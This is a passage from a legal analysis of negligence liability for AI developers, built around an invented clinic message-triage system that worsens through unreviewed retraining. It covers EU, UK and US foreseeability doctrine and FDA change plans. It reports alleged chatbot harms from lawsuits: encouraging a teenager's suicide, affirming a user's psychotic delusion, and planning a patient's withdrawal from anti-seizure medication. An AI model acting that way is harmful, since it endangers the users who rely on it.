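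It isn't clear how much use amounts to a change of purpose. If one member of staff asks the message system for a dose, this looks like foreseeable misuse, which the original provider should have anticipated. If the clinic tells all its staff to get doses that way, it looks more like the provider of a system with a new purpose. The distinction should probably depend on whether the organisation has adopted the use, although the Act does not set this test. A habit that managers know about and tolerate would fall in between.

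Under the version of Article 25 in force since July 2026, the original company must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the company has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A clear prohibition therefore protects the company in two ways, by keeping the use out of the system's intended purpose and by removing the duty to help. The clinic might then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to perform them.

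These duties will affect few disputes soon, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 25 reassigns the role of provider only "for the purposes of this Regulation" and does not determine who compensates an injured patient. A court could therefore find that the clinic had become the provider and that the company was still negligent.

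### Narrow applications and foundation models

English law has no statutory definition of an AI system's purpose, so the system's function becomes relevant through the duty of care. The UK taskforce is more willing to find that developers owe a duty for narrow applications than for foundation models. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports that developers of narrow applications "may often owe" one. According to A&O Shearman's summary, people can use a foundation model in so many ways that it may be difficult to show that a particular use was foreseeable.

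This seems to give companies a reason to describe their products vaguely. Two firms could sell the same model, one as a dose calculator and the other as a general assistant. The calculator answers 10,000 questions a month. The assistant answers 50 million, of which one in a thousand is about a dose. It therefore answers 50,000 dose questions, five times as many as the calculator, yet its developer can say that doses are a tiny part of what it does. If a court looked at the share of use, the firm likely to injure more people would find it easier to escape a duty. The number of dose questions is a better guide than their share to whether the firm should have seen the danger.

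The taskforce has reason to be cautious, because a foundation model developer cannot test every use, and a company that builds a medical product on the model knows much more about the setting. In the draft Statement's example, as Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* describes it, the purpose was unforeseeable and somebody further down the supply chain, such as an application developer, had tested too little. It is sensible to hold such a company responsible when there is one. But many people use a general assistant directly, and then there is nobody between the foundation model developer and the user who could have done the missing tests.

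The taskforce is even more protective of developers where someone deliberately misuses a system. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce compares the developer to a knife maker, who is not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone. The more general the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be before its developer became liable for misuse by a bad actor. A&O Shearman doubt that the comparison is as strong as the taskforce suggests, because misused AI could do far more serious and widespread damage than a knife. The comparison also doesn't cover the clinic, because a member of staff who asks for a dose in order to treat a patient is not a bad actor, even if the terms of service forbid the question and the developer calls it misuse.

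A company that runs a model on its own computers also receives every question its users ask, whereas a knife maker never sees what its customers cut. When OpenAI launched a health version of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said, based on its own analysis of conversations, that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. A developer that has counted a use can hardly argue that there were too many uses for it to notice that one.

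A prohibition can also be evidence that the developer foresaw the prohibited use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) bar customers from automating high-stakes medical decisions without human review. Such a rule may help the developer by showing that it took some care, but it also makes it difficult to argue that the use was unforeseeable.

Litigants are already arguing about this in California. In its response to a suit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, OpenAI blamed, among other things, his "unintended use, unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT (Futurism). In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medicine (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They say she reduced her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero before she died. No court has tested the claim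 that this contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*). A pastor in Florida has also sued, alleging that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment for a blood clot in his lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

These are allegations, and on 1 December 2026 KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the developer responsible. But the allegations affect what a developer can say about the next case. OpenAI now knows that people ask ChatGPT about stopping medicines and that some of their families blame the answers, whatever it could foresee when it first released the product.

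Usage data therefore removes much, but not all, of the advantage of generality. A developer that publishes its weights sees none of the questions people ask the model, and one that sells to hospitals may have agreed by contract not to read them. A developer may also know that people ask about health without knowing that its model gives wrong doses of a particular drug. Whittaker, a member of the Statement's expert group, writes that the liability of foundation model developers will depend on whether *particular* uses were foreseeable. A developer that studies its customers closely learns more about particular uses, so a careful company could end up with more duties than a careless one. The law can reduce this unfairness by holding developers to what they should have known, which is already part of the taskforce's test for narrow applications.

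### Comparing the system with a person or with a better design

Once a court has chosen the function, it still needs a way to decide how well the system should have performed it. Izquierdo Grau describes two proposals from Spanish legal scholars, both written about defective products rather than negligence. Atienza Navarro compares the system with a person doing the same task, and asks whether the system's ability to learn substantially reduces the risk. Herbosa Martínez and Navas Navarro ask whether the manufacturer could have avoided or reduced the harmful behaviour by adopting a reasonable alternative.

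Suppose a receptionist working without the system would miss four of a clinic's 40 urgent messages. The January version misses two, which halves the risk. From June, the troubled clinic's copy misses six, so it is worse than the receptionist. A third copy, at another clinic, has slipped slightly and misses three, which is still better than the receptionist. But if a simple check on cleared flags would have kept it at two, the company had a reasonable alternative and did not use it. The company would probably not be liable for this copy under the human yardstick, but it might be under the design yardstick.

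Comparing the system with a person is appealing because patients would otherwise have depended on one, but people vary in how well they do the job. The receptionist may have been tired, and a nurse might have missed only one message. Few clinics measured their staff's performance before they bought the software. An average can also hide mistakes that hardly any person would make, such as ignoring a message from someone who had run out of insulin, which the toy model in the previous section did after two corrections about tablets. And as systems improve, the human standard becomes too easy to meet. A system that once missed one message in 40 could start missing three in 40 and still beat the receptionist.

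The design yardstick is harder on developers who leave out cheap precautions, and it suits negligence better because it concerns what the company could have done. American courts often use a version of it to judge product design. Courts may judge with hindsight, however, because almost any failure suggests a fix once it has happened. They also have to compare whole designs. A version that caught 39 urgent messages but wrongly marked several hundred ordinary ones as urgent would not clearly be better, because staff would soon stop trusting the marks.

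This test may burden claimants, because they have to identify the precaution the developer failed to take. An essay in Noema argues that American negligence law makes AI developers liable only if they fail to take well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. If so, an industry in which nobody checks cleared flags might set itself a low standard. Courts don't have to accept an industry's habits as reasonable, but a claimant who can point to a competitor's better product is in a much stronger position than one who can only propose an untried precaution.

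The two comparisons are useful for different decisions. A clinic choosing whether to rely on the system should compare it with the staff who would otherwise do the work. The company's choices about how to build and retrain the system are better judged against other designs it could have used, since a system can be well worth having even if it was carelessly made.

### The dosing questions

Suppose that in June the clinic's staff start typing their dose questions into a box the company provided for asking why a message was marked. On 1 September, an engineer reading the logs for another reason notices 30 dose questions and tells a manager. The wrong dose follows in October.

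| Function | Do doses count before 1 September? | Do they count afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | No, unless the marketing suggested it | No, unless the marketing suggested it |
| Uses foreseeable at release | Arguably, because of the open text box | Arguably, for the same reason |
| Uses the developer later learned of | Only if the company should have looked sooner | Yes |
| Everything the system can do | Yes | Yes |

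Before September, the company's best argument is that it sold a narrow tool for a stated purpose. The argument would be strong if the system could only mark messages, but it is weaker because the company connected a foundation model to an open text box and gave it to people who handle medicines all day. The company cannot easily say, as the model's original developer might, that there were too many possible uses to consider, because it knew its customers were clinics, and a dose is one of the first things clinic staff might ask about. If the sales material called the product an assistant for the whole clinic, even the stated purpose might include questions about doses.

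The January tests never covered dose answers. The human yardstick for these would be a nurse with a standard reference book, who might do very well. An even simpler comparison is with an alternative design in which the box declines questions about doses and refers staff to the reference book. This would have cost little and would not have affected the function the clinics were paying for. A company that wanted to offer dose answers would need to test them properly first, and might find that the system gave good ones.

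From 1 September the company can no longer rely on the stated purpose alone. It knows that a particular clinic is using its system for doses, that the company has never tested the answers, and that a mistake could injure a patient. The terms of service still matter, because a clinic that ignored a clear prohibition may share the blame, but they don't change what the company knows. The company would be in a similar position if the engineer had told nobody, because a company is generally taken to know what its staff learn in their work.

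The patient harmed in October can therefore base an argument on what the company knew. A patient given the same wrong answer in July would have to show that the company should have expected the question when it built the text box, or should have read its logs sooner.

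## Deciding what harm was foreseeable, and at what date

The patient whose urgent message went unmarked faces a different problem from the patient given the wrong dose. The company would admit that it expected some missed messages, since its own tests in January showed that the system missed one in 20. But it would say that nobody could have predicted this miss, which came from a staff habit at one of the 50 clinics.

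Both statements may be true. Which one matters depends on how broadly the court describes the harm and which date it uses to judge what the company should have known.

### How broadly to describe the harm

In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a London council had left a rotten boat on the grass beside a block of flats. Two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and broke his back. The council admitted that it should have removed the boat, because a child might climb on it and fall through the planks. The Court of Appeal rejected the boy's claim because this was a different kind of accident. The House of Lords restored the claim, describing the risk as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) cites *Jolley* among several personal injury cases in which British courts took a claimant-friendly approach to foreseeability.

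A court could also describe the unmarked message in several ways. The broadest description is that the system missed an urgent message. The narrowest is that it missed one because staff at this clinic routinely cleared one kind of flag. A description between these is that a clinic's copy got worse as it retrained on the staff's corrections.

The broadest description of the harm covers too much, because it includes both the two misses a month that each clinic could expect from the January version and the four extra misses that began in June. The narrowest description would excuse almost any developer, because every fault that a system learns has its own history.

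The middle description is the most useful because it matches the decision the company had to make in January about whether to check each retrained copy before a clinic relied on it. The company did not need to guess which habit would spoil which copy to see the point of checking. More generally, a court could describe the harm at the level of detail that a careful developer could have acted on.

### Which date counts

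English courts judge a defendant by what people knew when it acted. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), spinal anaesthetics had left two men paralysed in 1947. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Few doctors knew of the danger until a textbook described it in 1951. The Court of Appeal found no negligence, and Lord Denning warned against looking at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital that did the same in 1954 would be negligent.

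The date therefore depends on the conduct the claimant complains about. If the patient says the company should never have released a system that retrained on cleared flags, the court considers what harm was foreseeable in January. If the complaint is that the company put a worse copy into service, the relevant date is that of the June retraining. A patient who says the company ignored a warning must show when the warning arrived. For example, the clinic might have told the company on 1 August that staff had found several urgent messages unmarked.

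| Description of the harm | Foreseeable at release in January? | At the June retraining? | After the complaint on 1 August? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system misses an urgent message | Yes, because tests showed that it missed 5% | Yes | Yes |
| A copy gets worse as it retrains on corrections | Probably, because this is a known risk of retraining | Probably, and a test against the January version might have shown it | Yes |
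| A copy gets worse because staff clear one kind of flag | Arguably, because the company chose to count every cleared flag as a correction | Arguably, with a stronger case if anyone had looked at the corrections | Yes, if an ordinary investigation would have found the cause |

The date makes no difference in the first row but matters a great deal in the last. A claimant who persuades the court to use a broad description doesn't need evidence of a warning, but one limited to a narrow description needs the complaint and probably also needs to show what the company would have found by investigating it.

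It would be a poor defence for the company to object to the June date because the retraining runs automatically and nobody decided anything in June. If the company made its only decision in January, it decided then to put 450 future versions into service without looking at them, and the court can ask what a reasonable company would have expected from that. The company could also have stopped the retraining in any month.

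Later knowledge does not make earlier conduct careless. If the patient had been harmed in March, before the clinic's copy declined, the August complaint would be irrelevant. But each new version a developer issues creates a new date at which to judge what harm the developer could have foreseen.

### Unpredictability as a design choice

Foreseeability can come up at three stages of an American negligence case. The judge first decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care. A jury then usually decides whether the defendant breached that duty, and whether the injury was closely enough connected to the risk the defendant created (proximate cause).

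Judges have long disagreed about whether foreseeability is part of duty or of proximate cause. In *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928), a guard accidentally knocked down a package of fireworks, which exploded and led to a bystander's injury some distance away. The majority of New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. The dissenting judge thought that the railway owed a duty to everyone and that her distance from the accident was a matter of proximate cause.

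The disagreement matters because a judge who finds no duty can end a case before a jury hears it. According to Abungu, courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty stage, while most states have kept it. Some courts, including New York's, look closely at the facts of the particular injury when deciding whether there was a duty. An AI developer in those courts could argue that no reasonable developer could have anticipated the way its system failed, and win without having to explain how it tested the system.

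Abungu thinks this lets developers benefit from a problem they created. Drawing on work by Andrew Selbst and colleagues, Abungu treats the unpredictability of modern AI as a consequence of what engineers choose to specify and what they leave out. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the water comes from. Similarly, the developer of a learning system specifies a goal but not the rules for reaching it, which the system learns in training. Many legal scholars instead treat unpredictability as a fact about the technology, a view that makes it hard to blame anyone for what a system does.

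Developers could use simpler models, such as decision trees, whose rules a person can read. They usually prefer models with billions of weights because these are more accurate or can do more. Abungu concludes that developers should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they accepted in exchange for better performance. American courts have sometimes reasoned similarly about evidence. In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at the same time and the injured man could not tell whose shot hit him. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he was not the cause.

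Abungu considers three replies. The first is that unpredictability comes from the technology itself, for example from abilities that emerge unexpectedly during training. Abungu calls this persuasive but incomplete, because developers know of the risk and build such systems anyway. The second is that AI companies spend heavily on understanding their models. Abungu answers that they mostly do so after choosing designs that are hard to understand. The third is that the whole industry uses these designs, but American courts have often held that a common practice can still be careless.

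The first reply is stronger than Abungu allows. A decision tree could not read patients' messages nearly as well as a language model, so the company's choice may have been between an unpredictable product and no product. Few people would call it careless to choose the product if it catches twice as many urgent messages as a receptionist would. But Abungu's argument works much better for changes after release. The company could have sold the January version and left it alone, or retrained it only on corrections that somebody had reviewed. Instead, it chose to let each copy learn from every cleared flag, which was easy to avoid, unlike the use of a language model.

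### Abungu's proposed rule

Abungu would leave the law alone in states that already presume a duty. Where judges can set that presumption aside for policy reasons, Abungu would allow this only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security. The largest change would be in states that examine the particular injury. Judges there would treat the foreseeability test for a duty as met whenever an autonomous AI agent caused personal injury through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended).

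In one of Abungu's examples, an agent that schedules operations at a hospital wrongly gives a heart patient a low priority, and the patient dies. Under the detailed approach, the developer could argue that the error arose from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and a judge might dismiss the claim. Under Abungu's rule, the family would not need to show that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error, but they would still have to persuade a jury that the developer had been careless and that the death was closely enough connected to that carelessness.

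The claimant would not have to trace the injury to a particular design choice either. Abungu reasons that the choices that make these systems unpredictable also make them work. This helps claimants, but it weakens the link between the argument and the rule. The argument bases the developer's duty on its choices, yet the duty would also cover an injury unrelated to any choice that made the system harder to predict. This may not matter much in practice, because the rule covers only the first stage of a negligence claim.

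The proposal covers only personal injury, and only agents that work with little or no human oversight. The message system probably falls outside it, because it only marks messages for staff to read. This exclusion is slightly odd, because the argument depends on the developer's choices rather than on how independently the system acts. The company's choice to retrain on unreviewed clicks seems just as relevant as a decision to let an agent act alone.

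### Widening foreseeability at other stages

Professor Gabriel Weil would broaden what counts as foreseeable at the proximate cause stage. As Abungu describes his view, a developer should be liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if it could not have anticipated the specific harm.

Abungu sees less need for reform there, because juries already consider all the facts and seem to treat both sides fairly. But Abungu acknowledges that a claim can fail at this stage if the injury came about through an unexpected chain of events. The developer of a system that had changed would argue that this is what happened: a member of staff tidied the screen, the copy learned from it, and four months later a patient who had never met that person came to harm. A broad rule about duty would get the patient's case to the jury, but the jury could still find this chain too strange.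 Weil's change would therefore help the patient at this stage, where Abungu's would not.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that existing law needs less adjustment. Negligence requires only that a *category* of harm was foreseeable, and everyone knows that AI systems make errors. Herbosch makes the point mainly about deployers. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool can predict that it will misread some scans, though not which ones, and can decide how closely to check it. On this view the clinic, like the company, could foresee unmarked messages from the day the clinic bought the system.

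Herbosch's confidence depends on the system doing a limited job. A scan reader can misread scans and a self-driving car can crash, so the category of harm is obvious in each case. Herbosch accepts that more capable systems could behave in ways that make even the category unpredictable. This matters for products built on foundation models. The message system, for example, was sold to sort messages but also turned out to give doses. A wrong dose is a different category of harm from an unmarked message, and whether it was foreseeable depends partly on which uses the court takes into account.

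The three views are more compatible than they first appear. Abungu wants to stop judges from ending cases early, and Weil wants to stop juries from rejecting a claim merely because the injury happened in an unusual way. Herbosch mostly thinks the law already works this way. A claimant in New York might need Abungu's rule, while one in a state that presumes a duty would gain more from Weil's.

### The objection that everything becomes foreseeable

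Broad categories again raise the worry that foreseeability would exclude nothing, which would make negligence look much like strict liability. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating made a version of this objection about negligence generally, before modern AI. According to Abungu, they argued that a duty to prevent injuries nobody could foresee is unreasonably burdensome, and doubted that it would make anyone more careful, since people cannot take precautions against what they cannot anticipate.

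Abungu replies that foreseeability would still limit liability, because the jury would consider it when deciding breach and proximate cause. Abungu accepts that the point about precautions is more persuasive, but thinks a broad duty could still encourage general precautions, such as using models that are easier to understand. A broad duty would also give injured people a better chance of a hearing.

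The message system shows that Abungu is right about how this approach differs from strict liability. Suppose that at another clinic, the copy still misses only two urgent messages a month, and one of those misses harms a patient. Strict liability would make the company pay for every injury its system caused, including this one. Under Abungu's approach, the company would owe the patient a duty, but if 95% was a reasonable standard for the job and the company had checked the copy properly, it would not have breached that duty and the patient would lose.

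The objection is stronger once legal costs are included. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of winning $1 million, and a trial would cost the company $200,000. A company that cared only about money would pay up to $300,000 to avoid a trial. If a judge can dismiss the claim at the start, the patient can demand far less. A broad duty can therefore make careful developers pay for injuries that were not their fault, even though the law does not require them to.

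This is one reason why Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants judges to keep the power to find no duty. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, generally favours negligence as the basis for AI developers' liability. But developers do not receive all the benefits of a useful model, so the threat of lawsuits could lead them to withhold abilities that would do more good than harm. California's highest court used this power in *Kuciemba v Victory Woodworks* (2023), where a worker allegedly caught Covid-19 at work and infected his wife. The court accepted that the harm was foreseeable, but held that the employer owed the wife no duty because the consequences for society would be too great.

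Abungu's "extraordinary" exceptions seem too narrow if they would exclude that kind of reasoning. It is less clear that a judge should use the power to protect the message system. The clinics would lose little if the company had to defend its retraining in court, and the company could keep selling the January version.

### Garcia v Character Technologies

An American court has treated foreseeability broadly in a case about a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. She alleged that he had become dependent on the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, including negligence.

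Florida separates the stages much as Abungu recommends. In *McCain v Florida Power* (1992), a man was using a trenching machine when its blade struck an underground electric cable. The state's highest court held that the duty stage concerns whether the defendant's conduct created a general "zone of risk", and that the details of the actual injury belong to proximate cause. In *Garcia*, the judge found it enough at that early stage to allege that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing its product to the public. Garcia did not have to show that the company could have foreseen the particular harm to her son.

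The ruling gives claimants limited support, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at the outset assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. No jury decided whether the company had been careless or whether its chatbots had caused the death, because the parties agreed to settle. Ramakrishnan notes that in January 2026 Bloomberg Law reported this settlement and those of four related cases. One trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind other courts. But it suggests that Abungu's rule would depart less from existing law in some states than in others.

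A California statute in force since January 2026 prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so the statute does not settle how broadly a court should describe the harm.

### The English test

The UK taskforce's test, under which liability is highly likely "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", also leaves open how broadly a court should define the kind of act. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thinks much will depend on what the AI can and cannot do, how autonomous it is, and how closely people supervised it or should have. These factors help a court decide whether a given kind of act was foreseeable, but not how broadly to define that kind.

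The test also helps claimants because the word "unless" makes liability the expected result and unforeseeability the exception. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the taskforce's definition of AI includes an unpredictable link between inputs and outputs. If unpredictability is part of the definition, a developer can't rely on it alone to show that an act was unforeseeable. The developer would have to show that the *kind* of act was unforeseeable.

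For the unmarked message, the most natural description of the act is failing to mark something urgent, which was plainly foreseeable. For the wrong dose, the act might be "answering a question about medicine" or "answering a question that has nothing to do with marking messages". The second description would help the company more, although the company had given clinic staff an open text box. The first judge to decide such a case will have considerable freedom to choose between such descriptions.

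### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes a way to relieve some claimants of a different burden. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, or tells a user with psychosis that his false belief about his mother is true and he then kills her, the chatbot's behaviour itself suggests that the developer was careless. But the claimant may need expensive experts to show what the developer did wrong, and many of the people with the right knowledge have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

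Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, proof that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way would be enough to put the question of breach to a jury. The jury could find a breach without further evidence of carelessness, but would not have to. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Under either version, the claimant would still have to prove that the model caused the injury.

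The idea adapts an old rule, *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a court can infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless, even if nobody saw how it happened. American product liability has a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which could be used separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional civil wrong if a person did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation held by its users or other people.

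Ramakrishnan doubts that claimants who can rely on the malfunction alone would stop investigating what developers do wrong, because those seeking larger damages still have a reason to uncover bad conduct. The family of Adam Raine, for example, alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. The public learns about dangerous practices from such investigations, but Ramakrishnan thinks it unfair to make an injured person with a strong case bear extra costs for the public's benefit.

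The doctrine avoids part of the foreseeability problem, because the jury can find carelessness without anyone tracing how a design choice led to a bad answer. But the definition based on expectations raises the same difficulty about description, since the result depends on how the clinic's expectation is described. The clinic might have expected the system to mark every urgent message, to mark 95% of them, or not to get worse. One unmarked message is enough to show that the system failed the first expectation. Showing that it failed the second requires counting the other misses, and showing that it failed the third requires comparing versions. The first expectation is unreasonable for a system that the company sold as missing one message in 20, so the patient would again need the evidence of change that the doctrine was supposed to make unnecessary.

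The date matters too, because expectations change. People who have used a reliable system for six months will expect more of it than they did on the first day, and publicity about AI errors may make them expect less.

It is also harder to infer from a malfunction what the developer did wrong before release if the system has changed since. Ramakrishnan thinks a clear malfunction is strong evidence that the developer either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed the danger, or released the model despite knowing of it. That is usually a fair inference for a model that stays the same. But a clinic's copy might have passed every sensible test in January and learned the fault in June from people outside the company. The jury could still infer that the company had updated the system carelessly, but it would first need to know something about the updating.

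The doctrine is therefore most useful for behaviour that nobody would accept from any version at any date. Encouraging a child to commit suicide is an obvious example. A tenfold error in a dose of insulin might be another, if the system presented the figure as reliable. Most missed messages do not fall into this category, so the patient will need ordinary evidence of carelessness in those cases.

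### What a developer should have known

Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, points out that ordinary users are bad at predicting AI behaviour, because a system that sounds like a person makes different kinds of mistakes. The developer could learn far more by testing the system but, as with usage logs, it has a reason not to look unless courts also consider what it should have known.

Rane would go further and have courts presume that AI behaviour is more unpredictable than human behaviour. A developer could rebut the presumption with evidence such as published results or independent tests on a fair sample of real use. If the system keeps changing, tests from January would not be good evidence against a claim about its behaviour in June.

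### Hindsight

These judgements are harder to make fairly once someone has been hurt. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who had to decide in advance, 24% thought the city should take the precaution. Of those who learned that it had not done so and that a flood had followed, 57% thought it had been negligent. Telling people to guard against hindsight made almost no difference.

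Abungu notes that American courts instruct juries to consider what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. The experiment suggests that this instruction may not be enough. A broad description of the harm makes the problem worse, because once people know that the system missed an urgent message, "the system might miss an urgent message" sounds like a warning.

The figures for the troubled clinic show how different June would have looked in June. Suppose that nothing had changed at any clinic, and that every copy still had a 5% chance of missing each urgent message. In a month with 40 urgent messages, any one clinic would have a probability of about 1.4% of seeing six or more misses. But the company has 50 clinics, so the probability that at least one of them would have such a month is:

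1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 ≈ 0.5

Six misses at one clinic in June would therefore have looked like ordinary bad luck to a company that was counting them. If the same clinic had another six in July, bad luck would be a much weaker explanation. The probability of 12 or more misses in two months is about 0.06% for one clinic, and about 3% for at least one of the 50. On the live figures alone, the company had a real warning by the end of July, just before the complaint. A judge who knows what happened in October may be tempted to date that warning to June.

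If the company kept its old versions, an expert can run the June copy again and see what a test would have shown. This was not possible in *Roe*, because nobody could go back to 1947 and examine the ampoules. Herbosch says that developers need accurate logs of a system's performance to show that they were careful, especially if the system keeps learning or receives updates. With dated logs, a court can also see which corrections the company had received by June and whether anyone had read them.

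Even examining the June copy can mislead, because an expert who knows the cause will test for it. The expert will naturally try the kind of messages that staff had been clearing, and the fault will appear at once. A fairer test would use the messages the company was already using in January, or those a careful competitor would have chosen before anyone knew which flag mattered.

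## Setting limits on change before release

Before release, when nobody yet knows which fault will matter, a developer can decide which tests to run, how far the system may change, and what will happen if a new version does badly. If the company behind the message system had written those decisions down in January, a court would have to guess less about what a careful company would have checked in June.

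### Four degrees of freedom

The strictest limit is to freeze the model at release. The developer then has one version to test, and an expert can examine that same version after an injury. For the message system, one model would replace 450 retrained ones.

But a frozen model can become dangerous when its surroundings change, as the scan reader did in the hospital that replaced its scanner. Suppose a manufacturer recalls an inhaler and patients start writing to their clinics about it by brand name. Staff would soon learn to treat these messages as urgent, but a frozen system might keep failing to mark them. The AI company would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable, because medicines change all the time. Freezing the weights also achieves little if the instructions, the tools or a supplier's foundation model can still change.

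A developer with slightly more freedom can release updates, but only after testing each one and having a person approve it. This lets the developer correct faults without exposing anyone to an untested version. Between updates, the system has the weaknesses of a frozen one. The work of checking also grows with the number of versions. If a clinician spent two hours on each of the message system's 450 retrained versions, the checks would take 900 hours over nine months. The company could save most of that time by giving every clinic the same update, but a bad update would then reach all 50 clinics at once.

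When a system learns within fixed bounds, no person is involved in each release. The developer decides in advance what data the system may learn from, what it may be used for and how well each new version must perform, and software releases the versions that pass. This is fast and cheap, but how well it works depends heavily on the bounds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping a model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and testing it again if it moves too far. The distance between the two sets of weights would be a poor measure on its own, because in the toy model described earlier, lowering one weight by about 0.2 was enough to hide a message about insulin. A limit on behaviour, such as a minimum score on a test, is more useful.

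Under unrestricted learning, a system learns from any data it receives, and nobody tests the result before people rely on it. This option lets the system adapt fastest, which helps users who are tired of correcting the same mistake. But the developer's test results soon apply to a version that nobody uses any more. This may be acceptable for a music recommender, whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. The invented company chose something close to unrestricted learning for patients' messages, where mistakes are harmful and hard to notice.

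### The FDA's change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, has developed detailed guidance for the two middle options. A device maker normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, a statute has let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without applying again, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

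These rules cover only software that counts as a medical device, and software for the administrative support of a health care facility does not count. A company selling the message system in the United States might argue that sorting messages is administrative, but that argument seems weak because the software influences which sick patient gets attention first.

The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The current version, from August 2025, has the same title. Under the guidance, which is not binding, a plan has three parts.

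The first is a description of each planned change. The maker should state whether people or software will make it, how often, and whether every device will change in the same way. If copies at different sites will change differently, as the message system's do, the maker should explain which local conditions justify the differences. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and suggests setting clear boundaries for automatic updates.

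The second part is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change. The maker should keep the test data away from the people and programs that develop the model, and should generally gather it from different sites. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, to prevent a slow decline. If the only rule were that each version could score at most one percentage point below the previous one, the message system could fall from 95% to 86% in nine monthly rounds.

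If a change fails a test, the maker should record the failure and withhold the change. It may test again if an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is sensible when a computer crashes halfway through a test, but this exception also gives a company a way to explain away an unwelcome result. The FDA also asks how the maker will tell users about changes and monitor the device afterwards, and whether it has criteria for going back to an earlier version.

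The third part is an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, since changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together.

A maker will probably need new authorisation for a significant change that is not in the plan, or for a planned change made without following the protocol. Changing the plan itself generally requires authorisation too. If a maker departs from an authorised plan, the FDA may ask a court to stop sales of the device or may seize it.

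One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Its maker has permission to retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original device. A retrained version that passes can go straight into use. But if the maker discovers that a retrained version can also predict instability before it begins, it cannot advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Answers about doses would raise the same problem for the message system, since nobody tested it for them.

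Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an assessment of the impact.

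The researchers suspect barriers they have not identified. Timing may explain some of the result, because the final guidance appeared late in the second of the three years. Some makers may also prefer to sell a frozen device and apply again when they need to. The count does not show how many of the 43 devices retrain themselves automatically, so it is weak evidence that plans work for systems that learn continuously.

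### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes a similar distinction between planned and unplanned changes. The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before selling it and again after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23), as adopted in 2024, defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

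The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of what may affect compliance. The duty to reassess applies even if the company has sold nothing new and the modified system stays with the organisation already using it.

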